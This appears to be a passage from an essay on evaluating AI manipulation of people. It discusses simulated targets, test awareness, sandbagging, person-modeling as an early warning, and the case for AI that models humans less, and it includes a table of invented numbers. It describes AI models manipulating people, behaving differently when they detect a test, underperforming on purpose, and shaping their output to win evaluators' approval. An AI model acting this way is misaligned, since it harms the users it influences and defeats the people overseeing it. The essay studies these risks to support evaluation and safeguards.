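Tests with simulated targets are cheap, and a model can try to harm the targets without hurting anyone. But these tests could overstate how often a model manipulates people. Akbulut and colleagues generated artificial conversations alongside their real ones and found more manipulative tactics in the artificial ones, probably because real and simulated participants behave differently.

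A simulated target could also respond to different tactics than people do. In CogManip, models that used more manipulation met less resistance (a correlation of −0.89), and emotional blackmail had the strongest link to lower resistance of any single tactic. But among the people Akbulut and colleagues studied, appeals to fear or guilt were associated with *less* change in belief and behavior. The tactics aren't identical, and the CogManip correlation is between averages, which tend to correlate highly. Still, a language model playing a vulnerable person may give in to emotional pressure because that is how such scenes usually go in writing.

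Yue and colleagues had 14 people rate 1,680 of the samples. Human ratings like these help to show whether the automated judge recognizes manipulation, but not whether the manipulation would have worked on a person.

Before relying on simulated users, an evaluator could test a few models on both simulated and real people. If the models rank in the same order on both, the cheaper simulated test would be good enough to screen new models. The evaluator would need to repeat the comparison periodically, because newer models may learn to influence simulated users in ways that don't work on people. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary already worked slightly better on its simulated players than on real people.

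### Models may recognize the test

Bengio and colleagues warn that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. A model could easily recognize a manipulation test that uses invented phone plans and a tidy questionnaire. It might then behave better than usual, making the test understate its propensity to manipulate. It might also persuade badly on purpose, which would hide its ability.

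OpenAI calls the second behavior sandbagging. Its framework proposes either finding a test method that overcomes sandbagging or assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. For manipulation, an evaluator could train a copy of the model to persuade people in harmless conversations and then test the copy. Such training makes it harder for a model to hide an ability by not trying.

Comparing the groups also offers some protection. A model that holds back equally in every conversation will appear to have little influence overall, but if it has more influence when given a true profile, evaluators can tell that it is able to use one. Finding no difference is less reassuring, because the model may be unable to use the profile or may have guessed what the experiment is about. Evaluators can make guessing harder by hiding the personal facts among ordinary material, such as old emails or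 notes from earlier chats, instead of presenting them as a profile.

### Does modeling skill rise first?

Evaluators can already check whether modeling scores rise before manipulative power does, because many older models are still available. CogManip included some from 2023. They could run both tests on several generations of models from each developer within the same few months, so that changes in how people feel about AI don't affect the comparison.

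They would first have to fix a warning line for the modeling score and a danger line for the manipulation score. If they chose the lines after seeing the results, they could always find a pair that seemed to give plenty of warning. One solution is to choose the lines using some developers' models and test them on the others'. Suppose the results looked like this:

| Developer | Modeling score crosses the warning line | Manipulation score crosses the danger line | Warning time |
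|---|---|---|---|
| A | Month 4 | Month 13 | 9 months |
| B | Month 7 | Month 15 | 8 months |
| C | Month 10 | Month 11 | 1 month |

*Invented numbers.*

If each developer had run a full assessment every six months, the modeling score would have given timely warning to developers A and B but might not have done so for developer C. Perhaps C trained its model on conversations in which the model had to persuade people, so it learned both skills together. One such case would show that a low modeling score can't guarantee safety.

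The evaluator should also count false alarms, meaning models that crossed the warning line but never gained much influence over people even when instructed to influence them. The modeling score also has to predict influence better than simpler measures do. If a general leaderboard score or the amount of training compute gave the same warning just as early, testing modeling as well would be unnecessary.

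### What a high score should lead to

A modeling score is most useful for deciding when a more expensive test is worthwhile. A high score alone wouldn't justify blocking a model, because a good tutor or translator would also score high. Google DeepMind already runs lighter versions of its evaluations, including automated benchmarks, on updated models between full assessments, and it could add a modeling test. The test harms nobody, and if the score rose suddenly, the company could run a human study with swapped profiles.

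The results of that study would show which safeguards are likely to help. In the invented example, removing the profile would reduce the model's influence from 8 points to 6, so restricting its access to personal data would be worth doing but would leave most of the influence in place. If the profile had added 6 points and everything else only 2, the same restriction would remove three quarters of the influence. Where influence comes mainly from arguments that work on almost everybody, companies would do better to check the model's factual claims or to warn users about its tactics, as Smith and colleagues did.

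These steps treat modeling people as a normal ability that needs supervision. Some researchers have proposed going further and building AI that models people as little as possible.

### Should AI model people less?

The AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made this case in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They recommended putting more effort into AI systems that do useful work without modeling people, alongside research on systems that do model them.

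Their main argument is that the more closely an AI system fits its work to the judgment of the people checking it, the less their approval shows that the work is good. For example, an AI system might design the public transport for a new city. If it has no model of people, the city's planners can use their own judgment as an independent test, and a plan that looks good to them probably looks good because it would work. If the system has a good model of the planners, it may instead have found a plan, and arguments for it, that are good at winning their approval.

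An evaluator who reads a model's conversations to check for manipulation relies on her own judgment, and a model that understands evaluators well might produce conversations that they judge harmless.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worried about errors in a system's goals. A system that knows nothing about people might destroy them as obstacles to an unrelated goal, but a system whose goal includes a mistaken idea of what is good for people might keep them alive in terrible conditions. They added that very detailed models of people might be able to suffer, or might act as agents with goals of their own.

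They acknowledged serious difficulties with their proposal. It is hard to tell a system what people want if it has no model of them, and much of the work people want AI to do involves other people. A system may also develop a model of people even if nobody intended it to. This is especially hard to avoid in language models, since predicting human writing is a large part of their training. Removing their information about people would also eliminate most of their usefulness.

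The strongest reply is that helping people depends on the same skill. A tutor has to work out what a student has misunderstood, and an assistant that can't tell what its user means will follow her instructions too literally. Defending people against manipulation also takes some understanding of how it works on them. For example, the warnings in the experiment by Smith and colleagues explained how each tactic might influence the user.

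Modeling opponents may help defenders more than manipulators, because recognizing a hostile pattern should be easier than keeping up a deception that adapts to its target. This hasn't been tested with people. In simulations by Alon and colleagues, deeper modeling helped against deceivers but backfired against simpler players.

Limiting how much an AI models people might not prevent it from manipulating them. o3 persuaded half of its human targets while asking them almost no questions, and website operators can find manipulative designs by trial and error. The limit would do more against manipulation that depends on knowing an individual, such as recognizing the few users who will reward harmful encouragement.

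Kumar and Garrabrant's case is therefore most convincing for systems whose work doesn't involve people, such as those that prove theorems or design computer chips. Developers could leave out most data about human behavior without losing much, and people could place more trust in their own checks of the results. For assistants, it makes more sense to limit particular kinds of information. A tutoring program needs a record of a student's algebra mistakes, but it can teach her without knowing that she is lonely. When it is less clear what the program needs, developers could test it with true and swapped versions of each kind of information, and keep the kinds that improve its teaching without making it better at pushing students into choices that are bad for them.
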